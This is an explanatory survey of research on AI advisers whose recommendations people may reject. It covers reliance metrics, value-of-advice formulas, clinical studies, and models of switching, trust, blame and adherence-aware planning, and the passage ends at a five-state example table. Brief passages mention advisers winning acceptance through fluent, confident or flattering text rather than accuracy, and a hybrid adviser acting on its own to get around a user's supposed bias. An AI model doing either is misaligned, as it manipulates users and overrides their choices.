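# AI advice that people may refuse: when to give it, what to recommend, and when it helps

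## The problem of advising someone who makes the final decision

An AI adviser is a system that recommends an answer or an action and leaves the decision to a person. For example, a doctor reads a scan and then sees a model's assessment of it, a judge receives a score for the risk that a defendant will offend again, a driver gets a route, and someone with a job offer asks a chatbot whether to take it. This arrangement is common partly because the law can hold a doctor accountable but not an algorithm, and partly because rules such as the European AI Act call for human oversight of high-stakes decisions, as Berger, Analytis and colleagues point out in *Beyond AI advice* (2026).

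Correct advice therefore changes nothing if the person rejects it, and accepting wrong advice causes harm that would not otherwise have happened. Besides making the adviser accurate, its designers must work out what it should recommend to someone who may refuse, when it is better to recommend nothing, and whether people's decisions improve when they accept its advice more often.

### The advice cycle

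Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe the basic loop. A case arrives, the AI suggests an action, which may be wrong, and the person decides what to do. The value of the outcome depends on what the person did, on what the best action would have been (which nobody could know at the time) and on other factors, such as the time the person took. Then the next case arrives.

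This loop needs two additions, one of which is the person's first judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. In 20 of them, participants made a decision, saw the advice, and could then revise their decision. Without the first decision, the experimenters could not tell whether someone had changed their mind or agreed with the advice all along. Outside the laboratory, the first decision is often missing. For example, people use a route planner without first entering the route they would have taken.

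The other addition is that the adviser may give no advice on a case, which researchers call abstention, and the person then decides unaided. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that theories of advice-taking have mostly assumed there is always a recommendation to weigh. When the adviser can abstain, a person can also learn something from its silence, at least if they know the rule for when it abstains.

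### Measuring what people do with advice

Acceptance means that the person's final decision follows the advice. Counting how often the two match is a misleading measure of acceptance, because people can agree with advice without using it. Suppose that on a yes-or-no task a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 80%, with independent errors. They will agree on 62% of cases even if the person never looks at the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore separates this "agreement fraction" from the "switch fraction", which counts only cases where the person first chose differently. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) restricts its definition of reliance to the same cases. From here on, the acceptance rate is the share of contrary advice that people end up following.

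For numerical judgments there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates the share of tumour cells in an image at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) notes that the measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and that it can fall below 0 or rise above 1, in which case researchers often clip it to that range.

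People typically give advice a mean weight of about 0.3, but Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, note that someone who ignores 70% of recommendations and fully accepts the other 30% would also average 0.3 without ever compromising. In their experiment, 89 people estimated proportions of coloured dots, and compromise was the most common pattern. Either pattern can produce a mean of 0.3, and an adviser ought to treat the two kinds of person differently.

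Over-reliance is following wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Two ratios measure appropriate reliance when the person first disagreed with the advice: the share of right advice they then accept, and the share of wrong advice they reject. Rosbach and colleagues found that, among 28 pathology experts, wrong AI advice overturned a right first judgment in about 7% of cases.

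All these measures are hard to apply to chatbots. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask what to record when a chatbot argues for both options, or when a user finds its argument convincing but does the opposite. A long conversation may have no single moment of advice, and it may already have shaped the user's first judgment. The researchers propose measuring instead how much of the output a user adopts and whether the user achieves their goal.

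There are two standards for judging whether the person ends up better off. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Complementarity means that the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone call this synergy in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They describe an experiment that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. This was augmentation without complementarity, so anyone who cared only about accuracy would have used the AI alone. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%, which meets both standards.

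The right measure depends on whether full automation is an option. Where law or ethics rules it out, augmentation is a sensible goal. Otherwise, complementarity is what justifies keeping both the person and the AI involved, but experiments find it much less often than augmentation. Achieving complementarity also means less than it sounds. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, observe that an unskilled person and a bad AI can achieve it by performing less badly together than either does alone, that nobody can compute it until the right answers are known, and that it leaves out the effort involved.

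### What one piece of advice is worth

On a yes-or-no task the value of advice comes down to a short formula. Berger and colleagues start from the three ways in which an advised person can end up right. Both parties were right to begin with; or the person was right, the AI wrong, and the person refused the advice; or the person was wrong, the AI right, and the person accepted it. Subtract the person's unaided accuracy and only the changes remain. With a cost for attention added, this gives:

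value of advice = P(person wrong, AI right) × *r* − P(person right, AI wrong) × *w* − *c*

Here *r* is the probability that the person accepts contrary advice when it is right, *w* is the probability that they accept it when it is wrong, and *c* is the loss from attending to the advice, in the same units as accuracy.

In the earlier example, the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. If their errors are independent, the person is wrong and the AI right in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of cases, and the person is right and the AI wrong in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. A person who accepts half of all contrary advice, whatever its quality, gains 12 points and loses 7, rising from 70% to 75%. A person who accepts 70% of the correct contrary advice and 30% of the incorrect advice gains 16.8 points and loses 4.2, reaching 82.6%, which is better than either the person or the AI alone.

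| How the person treats contrary advice | Final accuracy | Net of a 6-point attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts half, regardless of quality | 75.0% | 69.0% |
| Accepts all of it | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Accepts 70% of right, 30% of wrong | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| Accepts all right, no wrong | 94.0% | 88.0% |

The 75% person accepts 50% of the advice and the 82.6% person about 55%, so almost the whole difference comes from *which* advice they accept. Accepting more advice without discriminating moves the person from 70% towards 80%, but never past it. Guo and colleagues separate the performance lost by relying on the AI too much or too little overall from the performance lost by relying on it in the wrong cases. When they re-analysed an experiment with law-school admission questions, they found that people relied on the AI more than was ideal. This lowered performance only slightly, while accepting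 the wrong recommendations lowered it much more.

To pass 80%, the person has to refuse wrong contrary advice in more cases than they refuse right contrary advice. In the example, those are 9.8% and 7.2% of cases, and the 2.6-point difference is the margin over the AI. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove the general version. If the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with, complementarity occurs exactly when this condition holds and the person also accepts right contrary advice in more cases than wrong contrary advice.

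They also tabulate seven clinical studies, which give examples of *r* and *w* among doctors. In a study of colorectal lesions, endoscopists accepted 77% of right contrary advice and 36% of wrong contrary advice, close to the rates for the discriminating person in the example. The endoscopists scored 77% alone, the AI scored 73% alone, and together they scored 80%. In a study of knee scans, radiologists accepted only 16% of right contrary advice and 9% of wrong contrary advice. Their score rose from 76% to 77% with an AI that scored 80% alone.

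Complementarity failed in four of the seven studies, and in all four the AI was more accurate than the doctors. In each of the four, the doctors refused more than half of the AI's correct contrary advice and accepted less than a sixth of its wrong contrary advice. The problem seems to be that the doctors often overrode the AI when it was right, rather than the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

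Pooled data show the same pattern. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that advice contradicted people and was right in 21% of cases, and people adopted 34% of this advice. Advice contradicted them and was wrong in 13% of cases, and they rejected 80% of it. By the formula, people gained about 7.1 points from the right advice and lost 2.6 from the wrong advice, for a net benefit of 4.5 before subtracting anything for the attention the advice required. Accepting all of the advice would have yielded a net benefit of 8 points.

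Advice also takes attention. Suppose that reading and weighing a recommendation takes effort equivalent to 6 points of accuracy. The indiscriminate person's gain of 5 points becomes a loss of 1, so they would be better off without advice. The discriminating person still gains 6.6 points, but their net 76.6% no longer beats the AI alone, assuming the AI alone would take up nobody's attention. Advice takes this effort every time it appears, including the 62% of cases where it only confirms what the person thought, and the effort may grow as recommendations accumulate.

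*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the limiting case of an ideal reasoner, whose expected squared error without advice is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). Here τ₀ measures the information available in advance and τ_H the information the person has. Advice adds a term to the denominator for whatever the AI knows that the person does not. This cannot increase the expected error, so if advice hurts, either the person is combining it imperfectly with what they know or considering it takes time or effort.

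The simple formula leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- Errors are seldom independent. Suppose both parties are wrong together in 15% of cases instead of 6%, with the same accuracies of 70% and 80%. The discriminating person then reaches only 79%, just below the AI. The indiscriminate one still reaches 75%.
- Mistakes can differ in price. Bansal and colleagues built a game in which accepting right advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice lost 16, and working out the answer oneself earned nothing. An AI that was right 80% of the time was worth precisely zero to a player who always accepted.
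- People sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI share. In a study of ulcerative colitis in Campagner and colleagues' table, doctors did this to good effect 52 times and to bad effect 15 times, and this accounts for more than half of their total improvement. Perhaps a second look helps whatever the AI recommends.

### Advice that is reasonable to accept

If the person in the example knows only the two track records, they should accept contrary advice, because the AI is right in 63% of the cases where they disagree. Yet the usual definition of appropriate reliance would count accepting the advice as appropriate in those 63% of cases and inappropriate in the rest, even though the person has the same evidence each time.

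*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues against judging people's reliance on advice by how the decision turns out, which it calls outcome-graded reliance. Fok and Weld ask whether seeing the best doctor in the world was inappropriate if the outcome was unlucky. Similarly, two loan applications can look identical and come with identical advice, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. The paper instead proposes strategy-graded reliance, under which people should accept advice when the AI can be expected to do better than they would, and refuse it otherwise. This seems right, but it does not cover what the advice is for or the time and effort it takes to consider.

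Advice is reasonable to accept when the person has reason to think it better than their own choice, it serves their goals, and considering it is worth the effort. This working definition goes beyond any one of these sources.

Grounds are evidence that the person has, not a feeling of confidence. A track record can be enough. If the AI is right 99.999% of the time and the person 60%, an unsure person should accept the AI's advice, and a rare failure does not make that unreasonable. But a track record alone supports only a blanket policy of always accepting or always refusing, which never does better than the more accurate of the person and the AI. To do better, the person needs evidence about the particular case. In Fok and Weld's example of a maze, if the AI only says that a way out exists, the person must trust it or solve the maze, but if it draws the path, the person can check it in seconds.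 Most advice can't be checked this way; for example, highlighting phrases in a defendant's file can't establish whether he will offend again.

The condition about goals matters because advice can be correct by the adviser's standard but wrong by the person's. For example, the fastest route doesn't help someone who wanted the coastal route. Ibrahim and colleagues make the related argument that reliance on chatbots should be judged by whether users achieve what they set out to do, since questions about careers and relationships have no standard correct answers.

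People cannot know whether a recommendation was worth the effort of considering until they have considered it. In practice they must judge by how useful the adviser has been so far, so the condition about effort applies to the adviser's record of interrupting as much as to any single message.

People often accept advice that doesn't meet these conditions. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how people can mistake fluent, confident or flattering text for reliable text, and how training can make this worse, because human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. An adviser could get its advice accepted more often this way without being right more often. In the formula, *w* would rise along with *r*. Rosbach and colleagues found that under time pressure, experts relied more on the AI, and wrong advice that overturned a right judgment led to larger errors. Some of the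 extra reliance may be reasonable, since haste makes a person's own estimate worse, but haste doesn't help them spot the AI's bad estimates.

People can like advice without acting on it, so a satisfaction survey can miss that the advice had no effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated an AI adviser's information as more reliable than a human adviser's, by about three quarters of a standard deviation, yet neither kind of advice changed what they did when rewards were at stake.

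### From one decision to many

The formula gives the value of a single recommendation, but most advisers deal with the same person repeatedly, and what happens in one case affects the next. The standard tool for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the possible situations, called states, the actions available in each, the reward for each action, and the probability of every next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next, so the earlier history can be ignored. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward over time. Such a policy can include actions that give something up now for a larger gain later. For example, a turn that adds two minutes to a drive may avoid twenty minutes in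 a queue at the bridge.

An adviser's action is only a recommendation. In the simplest models, the person follows it with probability θ, called the adherence level. Otherwise they follow their baseline policy, which is what they would have done in that situation without advice. It is unrealistic for a planner to assume θ = 1, because no driver always follows advice.

The adviser may also be unable to observe part of the situation. It can observe whether the driver took the turn, but not whether the driver trusts it or was listening. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the adviser keeps a probability for each hidden possibility and updates it with every observation. Suppose an attentive person accepts 70% of contrary advice and a distracted one accepts 20%, and the adviser initially gives each possibility a probability of 50%. After one refusal, the probability that the person is attentive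 drops to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.40), or about 27%. The adviser can then use that figure, along with its confidence in its answer, to decide whether to speak next time.

Bansal and colleagues' game shows why the hidden part is worth the trouble. Players went through 150 cycles and learned from experience which objects the AI tended to get wrong. Halfway through, the researchers gave some players a new version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. If the new version made mistakes on objects where players had learned to trust the AI, they scored lower than players who kept the old version, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

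## Models of how people decide whether to follow advice

Models of reliance differ mainly in which explanations for refusing advice they include. A driver who ignores a recommended turn may have wanted the coastal road, wrongly thought the turn was slower, lost trust in the app after it sent them into roadworks last week, or not heard the instruction. These refusals look the same to the adviser, but it should respond to them differently, by recommending another route, correcting the mistake, showing its track record or speaking at a better moment.

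### Aversion, appreciation and discretion

Psychologists studied advice long before AI gave any. In judge-adviser experiments, a "judge" makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice measure comes from these experiments. Judges typically favour their own opinion, and a common explanation is that they know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

Two papers on advice from algorithms report results that seem to conflict. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The difference may be partly because people in the first paper's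 experiments had seen the algorithm make mistakes.

Some later researchers stopped looking for a general attitude to algorithms. In *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022) use the neutral term "algorithm discretion" for a person's own pattern of accepting and rejecting advice. They model it as a probability of acceptance that varies from case to case. They report that earlier studies could predict this probability largely from how confident the person was before seeing the advice. More confident people were less likely to accept contrary advice, whatever they thought of the AI. Because people's confidence is seldom a good measure of their accuracy, they may refuse help when they are confident but wrong.

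### A first choice and a possible switch

De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, work out how an adviser could deal with a person whose reasons it doesn't know. The person faces a new problem of a familiar kind, as an architect does when designing a house for a new client. The architect can't state their goals precisely and has biases, which here means anything that makes a person choose less well than their own goals require, including limited knowledge. The adviser has no earlier data on the problem (hence "zero-shot"), so it must learn both the goals and the biases during the task. It gives advice in the form "have you considered doing this?"

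In their model the person decides in two steps. First, the person picks an action by a softmax rule, which makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × the value the person sees in it), if the person has no prior leaning towards any action. The number β measures how reliably people choose what they think is best. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they always pick their favourite. Second, the person compares the advised action with this first choice and switches with probability

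P(switch) = exp(βΔ) ÷ (1 + exp(βΔ))

where Δ is the gain that the person sees in switching. The second step can have a higher β than the first, because comparing two options is easier than searching through many.

Suppose β is 2. If the advised action looks better to the person by 1 unit, they switch with probability 0.88. If the advice is just as good but the person wrongly thinks it would leave them 0.5 units worse off, the probability falls to 0.27.

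| Gain the person sees (Δ) | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.44 | 0.27 | under 0.01 |

The model can also be used to calculate how much of the agreement with advice comes from switching. Suppose a driver sees two routes whose values differ by 1, and β is 1 in the first step and 2 in the second. Without advice, the driver picks the better route 73% of the time. If the adviser recommends that route, the driver takes it 97% of the time, so the advice accounts for only 24 of those 97 percentage points.

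In this model, people refuse advice either because they think the advised action is worse than their own choice or by accident. They judge each suggestion on the merits they can see, so the adviser's track record doesn't affect their decision. The model also assumes that considering a suggestion takes no time or effort, and that people respond to the hundredth suggestion just as they did to the first.

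### Learning goals and biases from reactions

As in a POMDP, the adviser keeps a probability for each combination of goals and biases that the person might have. After every reaction, it updates these probabilities, using the switching model to calculate how likely that reaction was under each combination. In the example above, suppose the adviser initially thinks it equally likely that the person sees the gain of 1 and that they misjudge it as −0.5. The person would refuse with probability 0.12 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. One refusal therefore raises the probability of misjudgment from 50% to 86%, and a second raises it to 97%.

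An adviser needs to give more varied advice to tell a person's goals from their biases. A tourist who refuses a museum on the other side of town may dislike museums, or may be unwilling to consider anything far from the planned route. If the adviser then suggests a museum on the route, a tourist who dislikes museums will probably refuse again, while one who won't consider leaving the route may well accept. So it can be worth making a recommendation partly to learn from the reaction.

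De Peuter and Kaski treat the adviser's own task as an MDP in which the person's goals and biases are hidden and advice changes the situation only through the person's response:

P(next state | state, advice) = Σ P(person's action | state, advice) × P(next state | state, person's action)

The sum runs over everything the person might do. The adviser chooses a recommendation using Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move by simulating many continuations. Each simulation draws one possible person from the adviser's current beliefs, tries a recommendation, generates that person's reaction and continues from there. The adviser then makes the recommendation with the best average result. Because the simulations include reactions that would change the adviser's beliefs, the average also reflects the value of learning about the person. In the day-trip task described next, the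 adviser ran 750,000 simulations for each recommendation and looked two recommendations ahead.

### Day trips and inventories

In the first of two tests, simulated tourists chose from 100 sights for a day of up to 12 hours. Each tourist was interested in some of 20 topics and wanted to limit admission costs. About half had an anchoring bias, which meant they would not consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. De Peuter and Kaski compared their adviser with several methods that first learned a tourist's goals, by watching the tourist choose or asking the tourist to compare trips, and then planned the trip for the tourist.

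Over 75 runs, tourists with the adviser had better trips than under any rival method once they had taken at least 18 actions. A hybrid that could also edit the trip directly beat the rivals from 8 interactions onwards. After two interactions, the adviser identified with 95% accuracy whether a tourist had the anchoring bias. After 11, inferring the bias worked better than assuming that every tourist had it or that none did.

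The acceptance rate rose over the first five interactions, held steady until about the tenth and then fell sharply. It fell because the trip was filling up and few changes were still worth making, not because the adviser's estimate of the tourist's goals was getting worse. The acceptability of random suggestions fell at about the same point. Someone monitoring a real system could easily mistake such a fall for advice fatigue.

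In the second test, simulated managers decided how much of three products to make in each of 50 periods. Unsold stock cost money to store, and running out lost future business. The managers overestimated or underestimated demand to varying degrees. These are the average rewards over 20 runs:

| Method | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 123.7 |
| Automation that sometimes hands a decision back | 163.1 |
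| Watching the manager, then automating | 165.6 |
| Advice plus some automation | 175.0 |
| Advice that assumes no bias | 175.5 |
| Advice that infers the bias | 185.5 |
| Automation that knows the manager's goals | 187.6 |

Advice performed nearly as well as automation with perfect knowledge of the goals, though the manager had to make every decision. When the researchers counted the manager's effort, automating without consulting the manager did best at low levels of effort.

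De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice to safety, since a person can ignore a bad suggestion, whereas a bad automatic change takes effect. But this advantage depends on how they modelled the person. Their simulated people compare every suggestion with their own choice without effort and usually reject the worse option, whereas the doctors in the clinical studies described earlier often rejected the better one. The adviser also knew the correct form of the model that generated people's reactions, and the experiments didn't test what happens when that form is wrong. The simulations show that knowing how someone responds to advice helps an adviser, but they can't show that real people respond as the simulated people did.

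Kaski's group has since applied the same idea to memory. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who choose sensibly given what they remember, but whose memories are wrong. In its simulation, a person sees an object in a maze and must remember it and walk to the matching exit. The method used fewer than 100 observed steps to estimate how fast the person's memory decayed. An adviser could use this estimate to decide whether a reminder is enough or the person needs to hear what to do. But the adviser must know in advance what form the forgetting takes.

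### People who cannot find out how good the adviser is

The model in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) is entirely about trust in the adviser, which the switching model leaves out. A doctor repeatedly decides whether to perform a biopsy while a machine recommends for or against it. The doctor has to learn from experience whether the machine's judgment is better than their own. They update this belief correctly, but they find out whether the machine was right only if they perform the biopsy. Otherwise, the belief doesn't change. The researchers call this "verification bias".

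The following example, which is not theirs, shows how this could matter. Suppose the doctor thinks that the machine's calls for a biopsy are right either 90% or 60% of the time, and that both are equally likely. A correct call raises the probability that the machine is the 90% one from 50% to 60%, but a wrong call lowers it to 20%. After one wrong call, it takes four correct ones to bring the probability back above 50%. A steep loss of trust after a single error can therefore be reasonable, even though it looks like algorithm aversion. If the doctor then overrules the machine's calls for biopsies, nobody finds out which of those calls were correct, so they can't restore the trust.

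According to *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, the doctor hesitates forever in some conditions, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. In others, the doctor may wrongly come to believe that the machine is better, so the same gap in feedback can also cause over-reliance. In its summary, ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, said that people who systematically override an algorithm are not necessarily averse to it, since their working conditions can stop them from learning how good it is.

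In this model, people refuse advice because the evidence so far doesn't justify following it. The obvious remedy is to collect outcomes for cases where the person refused, for instance by following up patients who had no biopsy. However, the model can't explain all aversion to algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants avoided the algorithm even after seeing it outperform a human, which a rational learner would not have done.

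### When advice changes the cost of a mistake

People may also follow advice they don't find convincing. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) considers a judge who fears being blamed for releasing a defendant whom the algorithm recommended jailing. The recommendation gives the judge information, but it also becomes a reference point that makes some mistakes more painful than others.

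Let *j* be the loss from jailing someone harmless and *f* the loss from freeing someone who reoffends. A judge who cares only about these losses should release the defendant when the risk of reoffending is at most *j* ÷ (*j* + *f*). If the algorithm has recommended jail, and the judge would suffer a further personal loss *k* from freeing someone who reoffends, the judge's threshold drops to *j* ÷ (*j* + *f* + *k*).

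If *j* is 1, *f* is 3 and *k* is 2, the threshold falls from 25% to about 17%. If the judge puts a defendant's risk at 20% after considering everything, including what the recommendation reveals, the expected loss to society is 0.6 from release and 0.8 from jail. The judge still chooses jail, because the judge's own expected loss from release is 1.0.

In this model, people who fear blame more follow recommendations more often, and their decisions get worse because they stop using information the algorithm lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that giving any recommendation can then be worse than giving none. This could not happen with the ideal reasoner of the previous section, whose preferences don't depend on what the adviser recommends. A refusal shows that the person was sure enough to risk blame, but an acceptance shows little about their own judgment.

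The proposed remedy is to reduce how often the AI gives the recommendation that people are afraid to overrule, or to add a neutral "don't know" for uncertain cases. The neutral option helps because it distinguishes uncertain cases from clear ones without setting a reference point for the person's decision.

The fear has a plausible basis in how institutions work. Doctors facing a malpractice claim have to show that they followed accepted practice, and overruling a standard algorithm could make that harder. An unnecessary test causes a doctor much less trouble, and nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if free. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, would have a similar effect even without institutional pressure. If the judge compares outcomes with what would have happened under the advice, and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the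 threshold in the example falls to about 14%.

There is little direct evidence for the model. McLaughlin and Spiess point to experiments in which people followed algorithms more when they saw the recommendation before forming their own judgment. This is consistent with the recommendation acting as a reference point, but anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards the first number they see, could also explain it without any role for blame.

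### Wrong beliefs and wrong choices

These models differ in where the decision goes wrong. The doctor who can't verify the machine has an inaccurate belief about it and chooses sensibly given that belief. The frightened judge may know how good the algorithm is and still choose badly from society's point of view. Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up these two problems, although they need different remedies. A person with wrong beliefs may need to see the AI's accuracy or better explanations. A person who has the right beliefs but seems to choose badly may not understand what each outcome is worth, or may be making no mistake because the researcher has misunderstood what they value.

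Their method compares each person with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the same share of contrary advice but chooses the best cases in which to accept it. Besides the law-school questions, they re-analysed two experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Telling them the AI's accuracy helped them choose which recommendations to accept more than highlighting the words behind its answer did, but the loss from accepting too many or too few was similar. In the other, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the ideal overall level of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing which recommendations to accept.

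However, the two measured losses don't correspond neatly to beliefs and choices. Suppose one person thinks an AI is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%, and another knows the true figure but fears blame. Both may accept too much advice, and their losses may look the same. Researchers have to ask about beliefs to tell these people apart, and even then the answers may not reliably predict choices. In the re-arrest experiment, participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction, and no fixed rule connected the probability to the prediction.

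Cognitive models are used to estimate how much people rely on advice when they give no first judgment that would show it directly. Tejeda, Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers (2022) built one for people who see the AI's answer together with the problem. It estimates what people would have answered without advice and compares this with what they answer when advised. Suppose people choose option A in 40% of similar cases without advice and in 64% when the AI recommends it. If advice never pushes anyone away from the option it recommends, it switched 24 of the 60 percentage points that would have gone to other options, an acceptance rate of 40% (24/60). Tejeda and colleagues checked their model against a second experiment in which people did answer first, and its estimates of reliance closely matched what people did.

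*Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) also starts from a model of unaided decisions, but assumes the AI's help changes how much weight people give to each piece of information. The researchers fitted the model to a randomised experiment on predicting diabetes with three kinds of AI assistance, and it predicted people's decisions well even with limited training data. An adviser could use either model to forecast acceptance, but even a good forecast would not show whether people accepted because the advice persuaded them or because refusing felt risky.

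### Whether behaviour can tell the explanations apart

Suppose an adviser observes that someone accepts 27% of its contrary advice. In the switching model, β = 2 and Δ = −0.5 fit this rate as well as β = 10 and Δ = −0.1 do, because the rate depends only on the product of β and Δ. A person with the first pair of values dislikes the advice more but chooses less carefully than a person with the second. The values β = −2 and Δ = 0.5 would also fit, and would describe someone who thinks the advice is better than their own choice but tends to pick what they think is worse.

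The last possibility is absurd, but researchers can't rule it out from the data. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any pattern of behaviour is compatible with many combinations of goals and ways of failing to achieve them, and that preferring the simplest combination doesn't reliably select the sensible one. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong.

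De Peuter and Kaski cite this result, and their adviser can learn both goals and biases because they gave it such assumptions. Their model allows tourists only certain goals, and avoiding a long walk isn't one of them, since distance matters only for the time it takes. If a modelled tourist keeps refusing distant sights that fit their interests, the adviser correctly infers an anchoring bias. A real tourist might refuse the same sights because of a bad knee. Mistaking this for a bias could do harm, because the hybrid version of the adviser can add the distant sights itself to get around the supposed bias.

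More observations of the same kind won't settle such questions, but changing the conditions can. The explanations predict different effects:

| Explanation | Change to make | Expected effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The person misjudges the advised action | Show its consequences | Rises |
| The person has other goals | Show its consequences | Little change |
| The person can't verify the adviser's record | Reveal outcomes after refusals | Rises if the adviser is good |
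| The person fears blame | Remove the penalty for errors made against advice | Falls |
| The person isn't paying attention | Change when or how often advice appears | Rises |

The last row reflects models such as *When not to help* (2025), in which a person may be ignoring the adviser. The tests do not separate the reasons perfectly. For example, revealing what happened after refusals might also teach people that they had misjudged the actions. Still, an experiment that randomly varies one condition gives much better evidence about why people accept or refuse advice than a long record of their choices.

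### Advising without knowing the reason

An adviser may not need to know why people follow or reject advice if it can predict how they will respond. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) describes each case only by what the person would do if an action were recommended, if it were advised against, and if there were no recommendation. A hiring manager may *ignore* the recommendation and make the same decision with or without it, *comply* with it, *defy* it by doing the opposite, or *change* their decision whenever they receive a recommendation, whatever its content.

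If recommendations never push people away from the recommended action, only the first two types remain. The adviser then needs to know what the person would decide without a recommendation and whether they would comply with one. A recommendation doesn't help when the person would ignore it, and it does harm when the person would follow it but would have decided better alone.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in an online experiment in which people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions, with different recommendation algorithms for different people. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they would comply only when uncertain. They outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm on its own, so the design achieved complementarity without a theory of why people refused.

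People respond to an adviser's overall behaviour as well as to single recommendations. Managers have good reason to disregard an algorithm that recommends hiring almost everyone, but a recommendation to hire might persuade them if it came from a more selective algorithm. People's responses to one algorithm therefore can't show how they would respond to a very different one. Randomising recommendations shows how much they change decisions, but only under the conditions of the experiment. To predict responses under other conditions, a designer has to make an assumption about how people will respond to advice. The simplest is that the adherence level θ is fixed at the same value for every recommendation.

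## Models of what to recommend when only some advice is followed

Even if θ is the same for every recommendation, the best plan can be bad advice. Suppose a navigation app can recommend a shortcut that saves three minutes over the main road if the driver takes every turn. A driver who takes the first turn and misses the second ends up in a one-way system and loses ten minutes. For someone who follows about half of the instructions, the main road may be the better recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, work out when this happens and what an adviser should recommend instead.

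### The adherence-aware MDP

Their model adds the adherence level θ and the baseline policy to an ordinary MDP, so the person carries out a mixture of two policies:

policy carried out = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

The adviser looks for the recommendations that give this mixture the highest return. The return is the total reward over time, with each step of delay multiplying a reward's value by a discount λ between 0 and 1. The model includes no reason for refusing.

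Let V(s) be the return the person can expect from state s onwards. Under the best recommendations,

V(s) = θ × max Q(s, a) + (1 − θ) × Q(s, baseline action)

where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward of action a plus λ times the V of the state it leads to, and the maximum runs over all actions. This is the equation of an ordinary MDP in which every action has a probability 1 − θ of turning into the baseline action, so standard methods can solve it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the adviser loses nothing by using a fixed, deterministic rule, which gives the same recommendation whenever the same state comes up.

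The equation also shows why the best advice can differ from the best decision. The adviser always recommends the action with the highest Q, which is the best thing the person could do at that moment, given their later lapses. A plan made for someone who always follows advice ignores those lapses, so it may recommend a different action. Both recommend the same action if today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's situation. For example, when a doctor sees a stream of unrelated patients, θ changes how much good the advice does but not what the adviser should recommend.

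### An example with five states

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet illustrate the problem with a person who starts in State 1 and ends up in State 4 or State 5 for good:

| State | Reward per step | Baseline policy | Recommended plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Go to 3 | Go to 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | Go to 5 | Go to 4 |
| 3 | 0 | Go to 4 | Go to 5 |
| 4 | 1 | Stay | Stay |
| 5 | 0 | Stay | Stay |

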